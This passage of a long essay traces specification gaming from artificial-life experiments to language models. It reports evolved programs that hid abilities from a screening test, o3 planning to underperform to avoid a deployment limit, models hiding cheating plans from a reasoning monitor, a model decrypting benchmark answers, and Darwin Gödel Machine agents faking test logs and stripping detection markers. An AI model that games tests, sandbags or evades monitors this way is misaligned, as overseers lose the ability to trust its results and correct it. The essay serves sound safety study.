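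An agent might not need to copy its weights to spread. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, considers agents that copy only the text that shapes their behaviour and use a model that somebody else is running. The text could be as small as one of Spafford's viruses. It would also be far less brittle than machine code, because a language model can usually follow instructions that contain a wrong or missing word. The company running the model could still cut the agent off.

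Even then, evolution would be slow if each generation took days. A Tierran organism copied itself in about 800 instructions, so Ray could watch many thousands of generations in one run. At three days each, a hundred generations would take most of a year, and people would be repairing machines and blocking the agents the whole time. Random mutation would achieve little in that time, but an agent that understood why its last attempt failed and changed its instructions accordingly might need only a few generations.

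## Evolved programs that exploited their tests and rules

Programs that evolved in the 1990s adapted to the rules experimenters had written, which often differed from what the experimenters intended. Researchers usually fixed the problem and published only the run that worked, so for years the stories spread by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected them through the field's mailing lists for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers. The collection gives examples of what can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens because they picked the best stories.

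By April 2020 the AI company DeepMind (2020) had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming. The term applies only where somebody intended a different outcome, so Tierra's parasites, the earliest famous case, are a doubtful example.

### Parasites and cheaters in Tierra

Tierra's 45-instruction parasites used a neighbour's copying routine. They reproduced faster than their hosts because they had little more than half as much code to copy. They could not take over completely. When hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from a copying routine to find one, and the resulting errors moved them up the queue for removal. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in a cycle.

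In some runs, hosts of 79 instructions took over, and parasites kept appearing but did not spread. According to Levy, the immune hosts no longer kept a record of their own location and size after making a copy. A parasite running their code lost its own record too and could not reproduce again. This defence took extra computation because the host had to measure itself again before every copy, but it nearly wiped out the parasites.

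Parasites that could measure themselves then overcame the defence. One successful invader was 51 instructions long. Ray identified it as a direct descendant of the original parasite, with one instruction replaced by seven new ones. He tested fourteen other parasites of the same length against the immune hosts, and none could invade.

Some hosts later evolved to exploit the parasites in turn. These hyper-parasites were 80 instructions long, 19 of which differed from the ancestor's. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control, measured the hyper-parasite, and stored the results in the parasite's processor. From then on, that processor produced copies of the hyper-parasite.

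This drove the parasites to extinction and left each survivor surrounded by close relatives. Organisms of 61 instructions then evolved that could reproduce only beside similar ones, because each relied on a neighbour to catch a jump and pass it on. Relying on neighbours let them be 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor. Organisms of 27 instructions, which Ray called cheaters, exploited this by sitting between two cooperating neighbours and capturing the processor as it passed. Ray told Levy that he had not expected to see parasites again, because the defence against them "seemed ironclad".

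This was the ecology Ray had hoped for, and he said it was what he had wanted in his "wildest dreams", so he had nothing to repair. The parasites depended on running other organisms' code, which Ray had allowed on purpose.

A less famous organism is a clearer case of specification gaming. Ray found it at the end of his run of fifteen billion instructions, in which each organism received processor time in proportion to its size. Tierra measured that size by the block of memory the organism had requested, regardless of what the block contained. This organism had only 36 instructions, but it doubled its measured length, requested a block of 72, and received twice the processor time it should have had.

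The trick required a second change, because the copying routine counted down from the organism's supposed length to zero and would otherwise have copied 72 instructions. In the evolved version, each pass through the loop copied three instructions and lowered the count by six, so the count reached zero after twelve passes and 36 instructions. Each pass took 18 steps, or six per instruction copied, compared with the ancestor's ten. With a double share of the processor, this was equivalent to three steps per instruction.

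Ray explained this in an appendix and described no fix there. Levy presented the same organism as a feat of compression, with a "genome half its actual size", and didn't mention that it had overstated its size to get more processor time.

### PolyWorld's cannibals

Yaeger, whose notes record the first two artificial life conferences, built a simulated world called PolyWorld and described it in the proceedings of the third. Its creatures lived on a flat plain, had small neural networks for brains, and saw the world as a strip of coloured pixels. They could move, turn, eat, fight and mate. Everything they did used energy, which they got from food, and a dead creature became food for others. Two creatures reproduced if they touched while both were signalling readiness to mate. PolyWorld used no fitness function once a population could sustain itself this way. Yaeger hoped to see complex behaviour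 that used vision.

In early versions of Yaeger's Polyworld, parents did not have to give any energy to their offspring, so each birth added energy to the world. Populations evolved that Yaeger named "indolent cannibals". They stayed close to their parents and children, and mated with, fought, killed and ate them. He changed the rules so that parents had to supply the newborn's energy. After that, the behaviour appeared only in occasional outbreaks, mostly near corners where creatures with poor motor control collected.

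Yaeger tested the explanation that people repeat today, that the creatures bred children in order to eat them, and found it mostly wrong. When he ran worlds in which dead creatures left no food, the same kind of colony still appeared. He concluded that the main advantage of staying put was a ready supply of mates. The free energy was a real fault in his rules, but it contributed less than the popular explanation implies.

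Other populations frustrated Yaeger without exploiting any fault. In a world with no barriers, whose edges wrapped round, one species ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, and bumped into enough food and partners to survive. Another species ran round the edge of the world. Neither needed to see anything. Yaeger changed the environment and the wiring of the brains until vision was useful, and some later creatures sought out food and followed one another.

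### Sims's virtual creatures

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with bodies of jointed blocks and networks that drove the joints. To evolve walking, he scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like crawling, but the first winners were tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. Lehman and colleagues add that some turned somersaults to get further. Sims fixed the test by letting each body collapse before scoring began, with friction and the creature's muscles switched off until its centre of mass stopped sinking.

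Sims's swimmers exploited errors in the simulator, which calculated motion in small steps. The errors grew when body parts moved fast, so creatures that twitched tiny parts shot through the water. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, triggering a collision error that threw them into the air. After Sims corrected the physics, creatures evolved legitimate ways of moving. More accurate physics would not have prevented the towers, though, because they fell much as real towers would and scored well only because the score didn't capture what Sims meant by walking.

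When Karl Sims had pairs of simulated creatures compete for control of a cube, some evolved to be very tall and fell on top of it. To prevent this, he made taller creatures start further back.

A repaired score can also fail. Peter Krcah, who extended Sims's work, wanted to evolve creatures that jumped. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some became tall towers that did not move. He then scored them on the height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground. Some creatures' scores improved nearly tenfold, but these creatures had a heavy head on a long pole, and they kicked off, fell head first and swung their foot into the air. Either score would have been a reasonable way to compare human athletes, whose bodies are fixed, but evolution could reshape the creatures' bodies to suit the score.

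### Ofria's organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria's case most closely resembles a current worry about AI, because his organisms evolved to behave differently when he was testing them. He was using Avida, a later system in which self-copying programs evolve much as they did in Tierra. Avida also feeds numbers to its organisms. When an organism performs certain operations on them, such as adding two together, Avida runs it faster, so it reproduces faster.

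Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. They can leave more descendants by performing more of the rewarded tasks, or by evolving code that mutations are less likely to damage. To isolate the protection against mutation, he tried to stop replication rates from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, placed the mutant alone in a test environment, and measured how fast it replicated. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system killed it. Otherwise, it went back into the population.

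Replication rates stayed flat at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to climb. He discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same numbers in every test, and they had evolved to shut down when they received those numbers. They seemed harmless in the test but worked at full speed in the main population, where the numbers varied.

The two accounts differ slightly on what the organisms shut down. The science writer Carl Zimmer reported in Discover (2005) that they stopped processing numbers, while Lehman and colleagues, who include Ofria, write that they stopped replicating. Either behavior would pass the screen, since an organism that processes no numbers loses its extra speed.

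This required no understanding on the organisms' part. Mutations kept producing faster organisms of many kinds, and the screen killed those that were also faster in the test. A few were faster only when their inputs differed from the test's, so they survived and multiplied. Ofria had meant the screen to stop adaptation, but it selected for adaptations that the test did not detect.

He then made the test draw its numbers at random, as the main environment did. This helped, but replication rates kept rising, because some organisms now performed a task only when the random numbers took certain values. An organism that performed the task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of looking slow in the test and so passing. One that performed it nine times in ten would still pass about one test in ten. One pass was enough, because the system tested only new mutants, not exact copies of organisms that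 had already passed. In a large population that constantly produced mutants, some would always get through.

Ofria's second repair worked. He stopped relying on the separate test, tracked replication rates down each family line in the main population, and killed any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism could now avoid being killed only by actually replicating slowly, which was what he had wanted.

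### When people wrote the stories down, and how they read them

| Case | When it happened | Written accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra's parasites and cheaters | From January 1990 | Ray's papers, from 1991 |
| PolyWorld's cannibals | By 1994 | Yaeger's conference paper, 1994 |
| Sims's falling towers | By 1994 | One sentence by Sims in 1994, with somersaults added by Lehman and colleagues |
| Sims's twitching swimmers | By 1994 | A general warning by Sims in 1994, with details from Lehman and colleagues |
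| Ofria's organisms | Before May 2005 | Discover, with the two repairs added by Lehman and colleagues |

In 2005, Discover described Ofria's case as happening "not long ago," so it probably dates from the early 2000s and provides little evidence of what researchers knew in the 1990s. The 2018 accounts come from the people involved, but they rest partly on memories more than twenty years old.

In the 1990s, researchers mostly enjoyed these results or put them to use. Ray saw the creativity of natural selection in his parasites. Yaeger noted that whole species had appeared with and without various errors in his code, and he took this as a welcome sign that they could withstand disturbance. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* links to a reel of bloopers showing "unexpected methods of cheating".

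In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. A landing that would have destroyed the aircraft was then scored as perfectly gentle. Feldt concluded that evolution could be a good way to find bugs, and his papers were among the early works in a branch of software engineering based on that idea.

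Sims came closest to a general warning when he wrote in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error. He also called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator. He concluded that the simulated physics should be accurate, which is sound engineering advice but does not cover machines that act in the real world.

In 2005 Ofria told Discover that harmful computer viruses might one day evolve as his organisms had, and that it was "going to be scary". His colleague Richard Lenski answered that Avida was a quarantine, because its organisms could live only in its language. Both were thinking about escape, as Ray had been. Neither discussed in the article what it would mean for a safety test if the program being tested could recognise the test. Others in the field may have seen the implications earlier, perhaps on the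 mailing list whose archive is missing.

Lehman and colleagues connected their stories to AI safety in 2018, offering them to researchers in that field as concrete examples of how hard it is to predict what an incentive will produce. They advised experimenters to look at their tests as an adversary would, and to watch what evolved programs do instead of trusting the scores.

### From evolved patches to reward hacking

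One system in their collection, GenProg, did the same kind of work as today's coding models. It repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, and it scores each version by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a program that sometimes sorted numbers wrongly, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, after which it and all the programs competing with it received perfect scores. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that stayed within the limit by sleeping forever.

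Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Reward hacking is specification gaming aimed at that score. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) described a model that learned during training to make test programs exit early or skip their tests, so that faulty code appeared to pass.

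METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported similar behaviour in trained models in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a faster version of a program. It found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. On one set of research tasks, o3 did something similar in about 30 per cent of runs. METR asked it ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

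That answer shows a difference from GenProg, where a sorting program that returns an empty list contains no representation of what its user wanted. The language model could describe the user's intention correctly and still act against it, so explaining the task more clearly may not be enough to correct its behavior.

The OpenAI team's model wrote out its reasoning before acting, often including its plan to cheat. A second model read this reasoning and caught most of the cheating. But when the team used this monitor in training to penalise reasoning about cheating, the model learned to leave out the plan and kept cheating. Like Ofria's screen, the penalty removed only the cheating that the monitor could see. The team recommended that developers not penalise reasoning in this way, so that it stays useful as evidence.

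Reward hacking can also affect how a language model behaves on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

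The team then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as much, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the other misbehaviour depended on how the model interpreted its own cheating. Nothing similar could have happened with Sims's towers, because falling over for a high score could only have made them worse at walking.

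### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often detect when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92.

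Some models change their behaviour when they recognize that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a chemistry test in which o3 came across a document stating that its developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50 per cent. In its reasoning, o3 planned to get enough questions wrong to stay below the limit. Ofria's organisms also passed a screen by hiding an ability, but only after generations of their predecessors had died in the same test, whereas o3 worked out its plan from a document during a single test.

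In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized a test and cheated on it. The model was answering questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. After long, unsuccessful searches, it guessed that the question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concluded that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release.

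Language models differ from Ofria's organisms in how they can recognise a test. His organisms evolved by blind selection and needed no representation of a tester, only code that produced one result for certain numbers and another for the rest. Changing the numbers defeated that code. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about how people test AI systems, so it can recognise a test unlike any in its training data. Randomising the details, which helped Ofria for a while, should help much less against a model that can detect an implausible scenario.

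The best evidence that models have such a representation comes from their internal activity. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in autumn 2025, reported that the model voiced suspicion of a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. Researchers also found patterns of activity inside the model associated with that suspicion. When they suppressed these patterns, the model behaved somewhat worse in some of the tests, so part of its good behaviour depended on recognising them as tests. A remark such as "this looks like a test" would be much weaker evidence by itself, since a model can repeat a phrase from its training without acting on it.

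Blind selection can still shape a language model. If developers keep changing a model until it passes a fixed set of safety tests, they may end up with one that behaves well on prompts resembling those tests, as Ofria did with his digital organisms, whether or not the model has any concept of being tested. Its answers would look the same in either case, but researchers who can read its reasoning and examine its internal activity have some chance of telling whether it has such a concept.

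Ofria's successful repair has a rough counterpart in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*, which OpenAI researchers published in December 2025. They built tests from real conversations with identifying details removed, so that a model would find it harder to tell the tests from ordinary use. This works best for problems that already occur in ordinary conversations. It is harder to apply to rare and dangerous requests, because developers have few real examples and would not want to wait for more. Ofria could watch his whole population and kill an organism as soon as it outpaced its ancestors, without putting anyone at risk, but a company that relies on watching real use may discover a dangerous ability only after somebody has used it.

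## Preventing, steering or freeing open-ended evolution

When evolution exploited flaws in their tests, Sims and Ofria fixed the flaws and carried on. Others disagreed about whether to direct evolution this way. Engineers planning self-copying machines wanted to prevent the machines from evolving at all, while Ray wanted evolution to run without any test. The disagreement arose because evolution can produce more new things when designers give it more freedom, but the results are also harder to predict.

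### Replicators that cannot evolve

K. Eric Drexler spoke at the 1987 workshop about nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things molecule by molecule. Yaeger wrote that Drexler's manner made him cringe a little, but that the underlying ideas were "dangerously close to unassailable". A single molecular machine would be far too small to make much, so Drexler expected the machines to copy themselves first. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* had already warned that replicators might spread through the natural environment and had discussed safeguards.

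In his paper for the workshop's proceedings, Drexler argued that designed machines would evolve much less easily than living things. Molecules in a cell drift until they meet a partner of the right shape, so a cell often tolerates a changed or additional part, while a machine with rigid parts in fixed positions usually does not. Drexler treated this brittleness as a safety feature. Ray wanted his programs to evolve, so he later worked to remove such brittleness from Tierra by giving it an addressing method based on matching shapes.

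Brittleness makes evolution unlikely but not impossible, so nanotechnology writers looked for designs that would rule it out. The best known is the broadcast architecture, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle developed in the 1990s. Von Neumann's self-copying machine carried its own description, but the broadcast architecture keeps the description in a central computer. That computer transmits instructions one at a time, for example as pressure pulses through a liquid, to many tiny machines, which carry them out together. None of the machines stores the whole plan, so they stop copying when the transmission stops.

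The arrangement also removes most of what evolution needs. A badly built machine might build faulty offspring, but it carries no plan that could mutate and be passed on. The next machine still receives instructions from the original description, so small improvements cannot accumulate over generations. In their survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) also recommended making replicators depend on "vitamins", substances that do not exist in nature.

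This design makes every machine depend on the transmitter, so a mistake in the description reaches all of them at once, and anyone who seizes the transmitter controls them all. The machines also can't adapt to local conditions unless they report back to the central computer. Freitas and Merkle thought the design would virtually eliminate the chance of replication outside a highly artificial setting. Their view is reasonable for accidents, but it holds only if nobody gives a machine its own copy of the plan.

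The designers turned to error checking for replicators that might have to carry a plan. Guidelines completed in 2000 by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler had co-founded, recommend encrypting a replicator's plan so that any copying error randomises it. With a suitable cipher, changing one bit of the encrypted plan scrambles a large part of the decrypted one, which removes the small, sometimes helpful changes that evolution depends on.

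A machine can also check its copy of the plan before using it, for example by calculating a number of k binary digits from the copy and comparing it with a stored value. If an error has scrambled the copy, the calculated number is effectively random. Only one of its 2ᵏ possible values matches the stored one, so the damaged copy passes with a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ.

If a population makes a trillion copies and one in a thousand contains an error, a billion plans are damaged. A 16-bit check would let about 15,000 of them through. A 32-bit check has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the chance of any getting through would be roughly one in five. With 64 bits, the chance would fall to about one in 18 billion. A damaged plan that passed would also have to describe a working machine, which scrambled plans almost never do.

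These figures assume that the check works. A machine with broken checking hardware would accept any damaged plan, but its offspring would normally have working hardware and reject the damage. A line of machines could escape the check only if the damaged plan also happened to leave out the checking hardware. Askenazi was in a much worse position with the Tierra network, where a single mutation could disable self-destruction and nothing inspected the result.

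The calculation does not apply to deliberate redesign. A person who changes the plan can also calculate and store a new check value, so the altered plan passes every time. A digital signature would be harder to forge, because producing a valid one requires a secret key. But someone who can build these machines can also build one that doesn't check for a signature. For the same reason, error checking offers little protection against an AI system that edits its own code on purpose.

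The guidelines dealt with deliberate misuse through legal penalties and restricted access to the technology. Companies could adopt them voluntarily, and in June 2000 Zyvex became the first to endorse them. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought they might be "a bit too cautious". Freitas and Merkle report that the US House of Representatives passed a bill in 2003 calling for a study of self-replicating machines, their release and the use of encryption. The final law asked only for a study of molecular self-assembly.

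### Breeding towards a goal

Most artificial life researchers could not use these safeguards because they needed replicators that could change. They let evolution happen and tried to direct it by scoring the results. Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, called adaptation "extrinsic" when it is directed towards an explicit goal and "intrinsic" when no goal is set and creatures adapt to their surroundings and to one another.

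Directed breeding can work well. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) point out in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that people bred wolves into friendly dogs, and that experimenters bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. In both cases people reshaped an animal that natural selection had produced, much as Ray hoped to domesticate the organisms from his digital reserve.

The breeders could see what they were selecting for and chose which animals to mate. People have had less success when they released animals into an ecosystem to produce an effect. Cane toads, introduced to Australia to control pests, had no effect on those pests and caused great ecological damage. "Killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production.

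Programs may exploit a fitness function, as Sims's falling towers did, and even an accurate one can limit what evolution finds. After the 1987 workshop, Yaeger complained that a system proposed by Stewart Wilson relied entirely on a fitness function fixed in advance. He expected it could evolve behaviour that somebody could specify, but nothing that would surprise them.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley later showed that scoring progress toward a goal can prevent evolution from reaching it. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved simulated robots to get through a maze whose most direct-looking routes were dead ends. Evolution solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs when they rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, and in 39 of 40 when they rewarded robots only for ending up somewhere new. Most of the robots that finished near the exit were stuck behind a wall, and the successful route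 first led away from the exit.

A search for novelty soon finds the exit of a small maze because there are a limited number of new places to reach. In a larger world, the search can go almost anywhere, and the designer gives up much of the control that made a fitness function attractive.

### Letting evolution run

Ray held that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection". Someone who scores programs can reward only what they have thought of. In Tierra, Ray did not have to invent the problems that each new parasite or resistant host created for the other programs.

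Ray's "never" is too strong. A fitness function can produce solutions its author did not foresee, as happened with Sims's creatures, and Ray could not know what better scoring rules might do. His narrower point, that a fixed score cannot keep supplying new problems the way competing creatures can, holds up better.

Kevin Kelly, a journalist who had covered the first artificial life conferences, turned this view into a general philosophy in his 1994 book *Out of Control*. He argued that machines were becoming so complex that people would have to make them more like living things, building them from many simple parts with no central command. He expected such machines to be adaptable and creative, and therefore beyond human control. He thought giving up control in exchange for these qualities was "a great bargain."

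Kelly acknowledged that swarms, such as a bee colony or an evolving population, are wasteful and that people can't fully predict, understand or control them. He advised using conventional machinery for any job that demands complete control and swarms for jobs that demand adaptability.

This advice is sensible when the two kinds of job are separate, but it helps less with a job that combines them, such as running a power grid during an emergency that nobody planned for. Also, the person who accepts Kelly's bargain may not be the one who suffers if an uncontrolled system causes harm, which is the same problem Spafford saw with virus experiments.

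### Measuring whether evolution keeps going

Kelly and Ray both assumed that free evolution would keep producing new things. The philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard devised a way to check. They looked for new genes that a population went on using, rather than counting all new genes, because most mutations are useless.

They first tried this in 1992 on simulated bugs that searched for food on a grid. Each bug had 1,024 genes, and each gene determined how the bug moved in response to one pattern of food around it. Each gene also had a counter that went up whenever a bug used that gene. Moving burned energy, so a gene that bugs kept using over many generations was probably bringing in more energy from food than it burned.

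Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, simplified the method so that they could apply it to very different systems. They divided a system into components, such as genotypes (complete sets of genes) or families of species. The activity of component *i* at time *t*, written aᵢ(t), is the number of time steps for which it has existed. They then calculated four quantities:

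- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components present at time *t*.
- Total activity, A_cum(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), is the sum of their activities.
- Mean activity is A_cum(t) / D(t).
- New activity, A_new(t) = (1/D(t)) Σ aᵢ(t), includes in the sum only components whose activity lies between two limits, a₀ and a₁.

The lower limit excludes components too young to have proved useful, and the upper limit excludes those that proved useful long ago. If a population contains three genotypes that have lasted 100, 40 and 5 steps, diversity is 3, total activity is 145 and mean activity is about 48. With limits of 30 and 50, only the second genotype counts as new, so new activity is 40/3, or about 13.

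A useless genotype can survive for a long time by luck. To account for this, the team ran a "neutral shadow" alongside each simulation. The shadow had the same mutation rate as the real run, and its births and deaths happened at the same times, but the computer chose at random which creatures reproduced or died. Any activity in the real run that did not exceed the shadow's could be due to luck.

They applied the method to Holland's Echo, the world of creatures that gather letters, and to two fossil databases, the larger of which covered 7,111 families of organisms. The results fell into three classes.

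| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive evolution | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Echo with almost no mutation or almost constant mutation, and every neutral shadow |
| 2: bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation, frequent interaction and a fairly high energy tax |
| 3: unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record since the Cambrian explosion |

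Total activity is diversity multiplied by mean activity, so in the fossil record it grew because the number of families grew. In Echo, total activity levelled off. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system of the time belonged in class 3. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Bedau had also tested Tierra and found no unbounded growth. *Diversity Evolution*, from 2002, reports the same result for every creative artificial system examined by then.

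The comparison was less even than the table suggests. The Echo worlds had a single site with a fixed supply of resources, which limited the number of creatures and therefore the number of genotypes. The fossil record covers a whole planet, and it exaggerates growth because younger rocks have left more fossils to study.

The definition of "unbounded" is strict too. A quantity is unbounded only if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, does not approach zero as time goes on. A quantity that grew forever in proportion to the square root of time would therefore count as bounded.

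In 2001 an artificial system called Geb passed the test. Channon's *Passing the ALife test* described it as a world of at most 400 organisms controlled by evolving neural networks. In a run of six million time steps and more than 580 million reproductions, new activity stayed positive and mean activity kept rising. Diversity remained bounded, but the classification accepted unbounded growth in mean activity instead.

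Channon immediately looked for faults in the test and found two. The real population and its shadow diverge during a long run, so the shadow gradually stops being a fair comparison. The mean can also mislead, because if a population always has ten components and keeps one of them forever, the mean rises without limit even if the other nine never last. When he used the median instead, the growth over the shadow appeared to be bounded. He later changed how the test compared the population with its shadow, and Geb passed again, though Channon remained cautious.

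*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends the statistics as the best test available, while admitting that few researchers use them. It also notes that they do not show whether new traits build on earlier ones or merely recombine them. A system could therefore pass the test without becoming more capable, and an increase in capability matters more for safety than a pass.

### Whether the plateau explains the field's calm

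If evolution in a computer always levelled off, researchers had little reason to worry about where it might lead. Their daily problem was that too little happened. Bedau and colleagues ranked creating a system with unbounded evolution among the field's highest priorities, and did not discuss whether success could be dangerous.

The plateau can explain only part of this attitude. Farmer and Belin described confinement as normal practice in 1990, eight years before the classification appeared. Participants at the Tierra workshop dismissed the possibility of escape because the organisms lived in a virtual machine. The people who most expected success were not especially worried either. Ray hoped for a digital Cambrian explosion when he proposed the network reserve, and Kelly welcomed the loss of control.

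The plateau probably had more influence on which dangers researchers discussed. A program can escape or flood a network without evolving for long, and researchers debated both possibilities in detail. How to guide a system that never stops producing novelty remained an abstract question because nobody had built one.

A plateau was also less reassuring than it seemed. Bounded systems had already produced parasites that overcame Tierra's best defences and organisms that hid their speed from Ofria. Measurements of the programs of the time could not show that a different source of variation would also run out. Bedau and colleagues thought that the global economy and internet traffic might show unbounded growth. People supply the new ideas in both, and language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

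### Creativity and control in AI

By 2020 some machine-learning researchers wanted programs that would keep inventing new learning methods, as a community of scientists does. Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman, working at Uber, asked whether anyone could keep such an open-ended search safe. They compared guiding it to running an economy or funding research, because the designer sets the incentives but has only indirect influence over the results.

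Ecoffet and colleagues distinguished three things that can differ. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, including safety. The explicit incentives are what the search rewards. The agent incentives are what the resulting creatures pursue. Even if biological evolution's ideal objective had been to produce a kind and intelligent species, its explicit incentives would have been only survival and reproduction. Humans acquired agent incentives, such as hunger and sexual desire, that once led to more descendants but now often don't.

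The Uber team argued that some such gaps have been good, although alignment researchers usually treat them as failures. People use birth control, make art and care for strangers, and the team wrote that nearly everything of moral worth comes from humans going beyond what evolution rewarded. They concluded that a designer might sometimes want an AI system to go beyond its incentives too.

The example is less encouraging for a designer. Humans approve of the values they came to hold, but any other species might approve of its own just as sincerely. If evolution had been a designer who wanted descendants, birth control would have been a serious failure. The Uber team acknowledged that much may depend on whether moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion. If they do, capable agents might discover them by reasoning, but an agent could know what was right and still have no motive to do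 it.

Their practical proposals do not require an answer to this question. One is to stop a search partway, make several copies of it and let each continue with different random events. If the copies produce similar results, people may be able to predict the search. Another is to give a search a list of solutions to find and a list it must never find, and to measure how often it finds the first and avoids the second. Filtering the final results would not be enough to pass, because a dangerous design may already have done damage during testing.

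### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Clune later helped to build the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a system that raised these problems in practice. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had imagined a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will be an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible for a complicated program, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. It also keeps an archive of earlier versions, as open-ended evolution research suggested.

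The system begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets it read, edit and run code. In each round it picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have produced few working offspring. The parent studies records of its own attempts at programming problems, proposes an improvement and changes its own software to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

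After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On another benchmark, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Newer language models score far higher on SWE-bench with simple software, so the comparisons within the experiment are more informative than the absolute scores. Progress soon slowed when only the original agent made the changes. When the system kept only the latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that had scored worse than their parents.

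The Darwin Gödel Machine combined the approaches that people had argued about in the 1990s. A benchmark steered its evolution, and an archive let unpromising versions survive. Its design also ruled out some kinds of change. The language model stayed fixed, and agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive.

The agents still cheated. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that built the system with the University of British Columbia, describes an agent that faked a record of running software tests. The record became part of the text the agent was working from, and the agent later treated the code as having passed.

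The team targeted this fault in a separate experiment. The agent's software put special markers in the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own writing, the model was imitating tool use. A scoring function checked for such imitations, with a maximum score of 2.

In 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 with changes that actually reduced the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its line, but it did so by removing the markers that the scoring function used to detect the problem, despite instructions to leave them alone. The team had hidden the scoring function because agents cheated more often when they could read it.

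Hiding the function was not enough, because the agents could edit the code that wrote the markers. Ray's team had avoided this mistake by putting Apocalypse, their routine for killing organisms, in the Tierra server. A record of tool use kept outside the agent would have been harder to remove. A k-bit check on the agent's code could have detected the edit, but it would also have flagged every useful improvement.

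Newer systems leave less of the process fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of a whole line of descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that systems such as Hyperagents let agents edit the procedure that modifies them.

### Whether safety has to come first

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that open-ended AI agents need their own safety methods before they are widely used. They presented the final version at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They define a system as open-ended if its products are novel and learnable to an observer. Novel means that later products become harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning. Learnable means that an observer who studies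 more of the products gets better at predicting the next ones, which rules out random noise.

The central argument follows from the first part of the definition. A test covers only what a system is producing at the time. If the system keeps producing less predictable things, the test results become steadily less informative about them. Ordinary testing depends on the assumption that the tested system is the one people will use.

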